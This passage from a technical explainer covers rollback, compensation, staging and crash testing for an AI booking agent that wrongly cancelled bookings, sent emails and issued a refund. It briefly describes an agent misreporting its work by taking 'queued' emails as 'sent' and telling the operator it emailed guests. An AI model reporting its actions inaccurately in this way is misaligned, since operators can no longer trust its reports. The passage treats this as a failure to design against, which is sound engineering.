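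The paper reports that on complex problems, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery by a model in both time and tokens. One weakness of the comparison is that SagaLLM's published code failed when the researchers ran it, so they repaired it. On one set of telecom tasks, RAC used more tokens than SagaLLM, averaging 176,000 against 100,000. But SagaLLM's planning went badly wrong in an extra run without limits, where it made 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before giving up.

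Two of RAC's rules would be risky in Ana's service. If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This rule is meant to keep harmless tools such as `print` from causing errors, but RAC would also treat a cancellation email as harmless. RAC also rolls back everything, so it would restore the nine duplicates along with the three real bookings. It might never start, because no tool call in Ana's run failed.

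Compensation needs permission as well. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that the token that allows an action should also carry its compensating action, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* likewise treats permission for an action as permission to compensate for it. That works for cancelling a hotel but badly for Ana's refund. Compensating for the refund means charging a guest €180, which an agent that manages bookings shouldn't be able to do, so a person should request the money.

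### What ACID means for an agent

Databases describe reliable transactions with four properties, known by the initials ACID. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, reinterpret them for agents.

| Property | In a database | In *Agentic Transaction* |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All of a transaction's changes take effect or none do | Effects become visible only after the required steps and checks succeed. Otherwise the system reverses or compensates for what it can |
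| Consistency | The result obeys the database's rules | The result fits the task and the evidence, even if two runs reach it by different steps |
| Isolation | Simultaneous transactions don't disturb one another | The same, extended to prompts, memory and working files |
| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash | Committed results survive, with their evidence and the information needed for recovery |

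The new definition of atomicity is weaker than the old one because it covers only what the system can reverse or compensate for. A database makes either all twelve cancellations or none, whereas an agent could send twelve emails, follow them with three apologies, and still meet the new definition.

Sun and colleagues built a data analysis agent that repeatedly explores the data, runs code and checks the result. Only checked results enter its workspace and memory. A small local model helps check the result by estimating how much the evidence supports the code. If the support is too weak, the agent discards the attempt and tries again, up to twice.

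On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, their agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code 64.0% with the same underlying model. With a stronger model, the lead fell from 10.6 points to 3.2, and their agent cost $0.61 per task compared with $0.12 for Claude Code. On one group of tasks, letting failed attempts into the workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%, which supports keeping abandoned work away from later steps. These tasks involved no emails or payments, so the results don't show how well the definitions work for actions that leave the system.

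### What staging costs

Staging delays correct actions as well as wrong ones. If Ana has to confirm a list before any email leaves, nine guests wait for her answer. The delay does little harm when the email is about a duplicate booking, but a guest standing outside needs the door code immediately. The operator should set a separate holding rule for each kind of message. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* warns that making some steps very easy to undo changes how people treat the steps they can't undo. Ana shouldn't be led to think that an undo button for bookings also covers emails.

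Some tasks can't continue without a real reply. If Ana's agent emails a guest to ask whether a second booking is a mistake, a notice that the email is queued isn't enough. The service should release that question as its own small task and start a new one when the guest replies. Mohammadi and colleagues similarly advise against making an entire long workflow one transaction, and recommend grouping only the effects that must either all happen or not happen at all.

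The agent may also take "queued" to mean "sent" and tell Ana that it has emailed her guests. The harness should use the outbox's records to write the part of the closing message about the emails.

An approval can go stale while the action waits to run. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent has found fit for release. A routine audit update and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. A version check blocks the release in both cases.

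A strict version check would also reject Ana's approval if she approves nine cancellations and then corrects the phone number in one of the duplicates, even though that booking is still a duplicate. The service could instead rerun the missing-duplicate check. If every booking on the list passes, it can proceed using the current rows, provided it changes only the status. If any booking fails, it should ask her again. Rerunning the check is safe only if it covers everything that matters to the decision, so the version check is the better default for actions without such a clear condition.

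### Ana's emails and refund, with and without staging

Suppose the harness stages the whole task at 10:02 and runs the missing-duplicate check. Ana looks at the list when she returns at 10:20.

| Time | With staging | Without staging |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The harness lists 12 cancellations, 12 emails and the refund, with warnings on bookings 7, 15 and 22 | The service cancels 12 bookings, sends 12 emails and refunds €180 |
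| 10:20 | Ana rejects the three flagged cancellations. Nine cancellations commit and nine emails leave | Ana notices nothing |
| Shortly after | She corrects the phone number. The screen refuses booking 41 because booking 22 still has the dates | She corrects the phone number and adds booking 41 |
| 11:00 | Nobody complains | A guest complains |

When Ana rejects the cancellation of booking 7, the harness must also discard its staged email and €180 refund. Otherwise the guest could keep his stay and still get his money back. The harness can find these effects if each one records the change it depends on.

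Staging helps here because of the check and the list. If the service had only held the emails until the run ended, it would have sent them at about 10:03. A fixed delay of two hours wouldn't have been enough either. The mistake was discovered because the guest received an email and complained, so delaying the email would also have delayed the complaint.

Without staging, the engineer has to compensate after 11:00. The run cancelled bookings, sent emails and then made the refund, so a saga would undo those steps in reverse. It would recover the €180, send the corrections and then restore the bookings. That order is wrong here because a correction should go out only once it is true. The guest of booking 22 would get an email promising a flat that booking 41 now occupies. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* notes that compensation is difficult when several agents have acted at once, and Ana's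 own edit causes the same difficulty here.

A better order starts with the bookings:

1. The engineer restores bookings 7 and 15.
2. The service emails those two guests that their stays are confirmed and that the earlier message was a mistake.
3. Ana chooses between bookings 22 and 41, and the service then writes to the guests affected.
4. Ana asks the payment provider to stop the refund, if it hasn't gone through. If it has, she asks the guest to pay the €180 again or on arrival, or accepts the loss.

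The guests of 7 and 15 get two emails each, and the guest of 22 gets at least two. If one of them booked another flat before 11:00, a correction won't bring that guest back. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that the user should get to decide on irreversible steps, and Ana could have made this decision in a minute at 10:20.

The service should hold the emails and refunds that follow from an agent's cancellations until the operator has seen the list of cancellations. Corrective actions, such as apology emails, should be the fallback for mistakes that both the operator and the check miss. These corrections should go through the same outbox, each with a link to the email it corrects and its own key, so that a crash during the repair doesn't send an apology twice.

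### Testing a crash after sending and a duplicate retry

Both tests use a copy of Ana's database, with fake mail and payment services that count what they receive. In the first test, the operator releases twelve staged emails and kills the relay after the mail service accepts the seventh email but before the relay marks it as sent. The fake mail service ignores idempotency keys but keeps a list of sent mail.

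After the restart, the relay should find the seventh email in the list of sent emails and send the remaining five, for a total of twelve. A total of thirteen means the relay resent the seventh email without checking the list, and a total of seven means it stopped after the seventh and five guests received no email. The operator then repeats the test with the list hidden. This time the relay should mark the seventh email as unknown, alert a person and send the other five.

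A test that looks only for duplicates can miss lost messages. Mohammadi and colleagues killed their prototype at four points, 50 times each. No effect happened twice, but in all 100 trials where they killed it before the effect ran, the effect never happened. The operator should therefore also kill the relay just before it sends the seventh email. The outbox row will still exist, so the relay should send the email after it restarts.

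In the duplicate retry case, the payment provider accepts the €180 refund but drops the connection before it replies. The library that sends the request may then repeat it without notifying the relay. In Li's experiments, such hidden retries cut the share of runs in which the action took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%. The provider should record one refund. If it records two, the operator should turn off the library's retries or make sure that each one carries the original key.

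The operator should also deliver the same request twice without any error, because a system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Mohammadi and colleagues compared methods on τ-bench with faults in 10% of calls. Clean success ranged from 20% to 63% with lost replies and from 53% to 73% with duplicate deliveries. In a simpler simulation with faults in 30% of calls, the methods differed more under duplicate delivery than with lost replies. Atomix kept all its runs clean under duplicate delivery, and no other method kept more than 18% clean.

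*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* cites work showing that an agent repeating a request after a restore writes it slightly differently. The operator can test for this by starting a new session after the twelve emails have gone out and having the agent reword and resend the cancellation notice for booking 7. The service should refuse, because the outbox already holds a notice for that cancellation. Arrival instructions to one of the other guests should still go out. If they don't, the rule is blocking any second email to a guest instead of only a second notice about the same cancellation.
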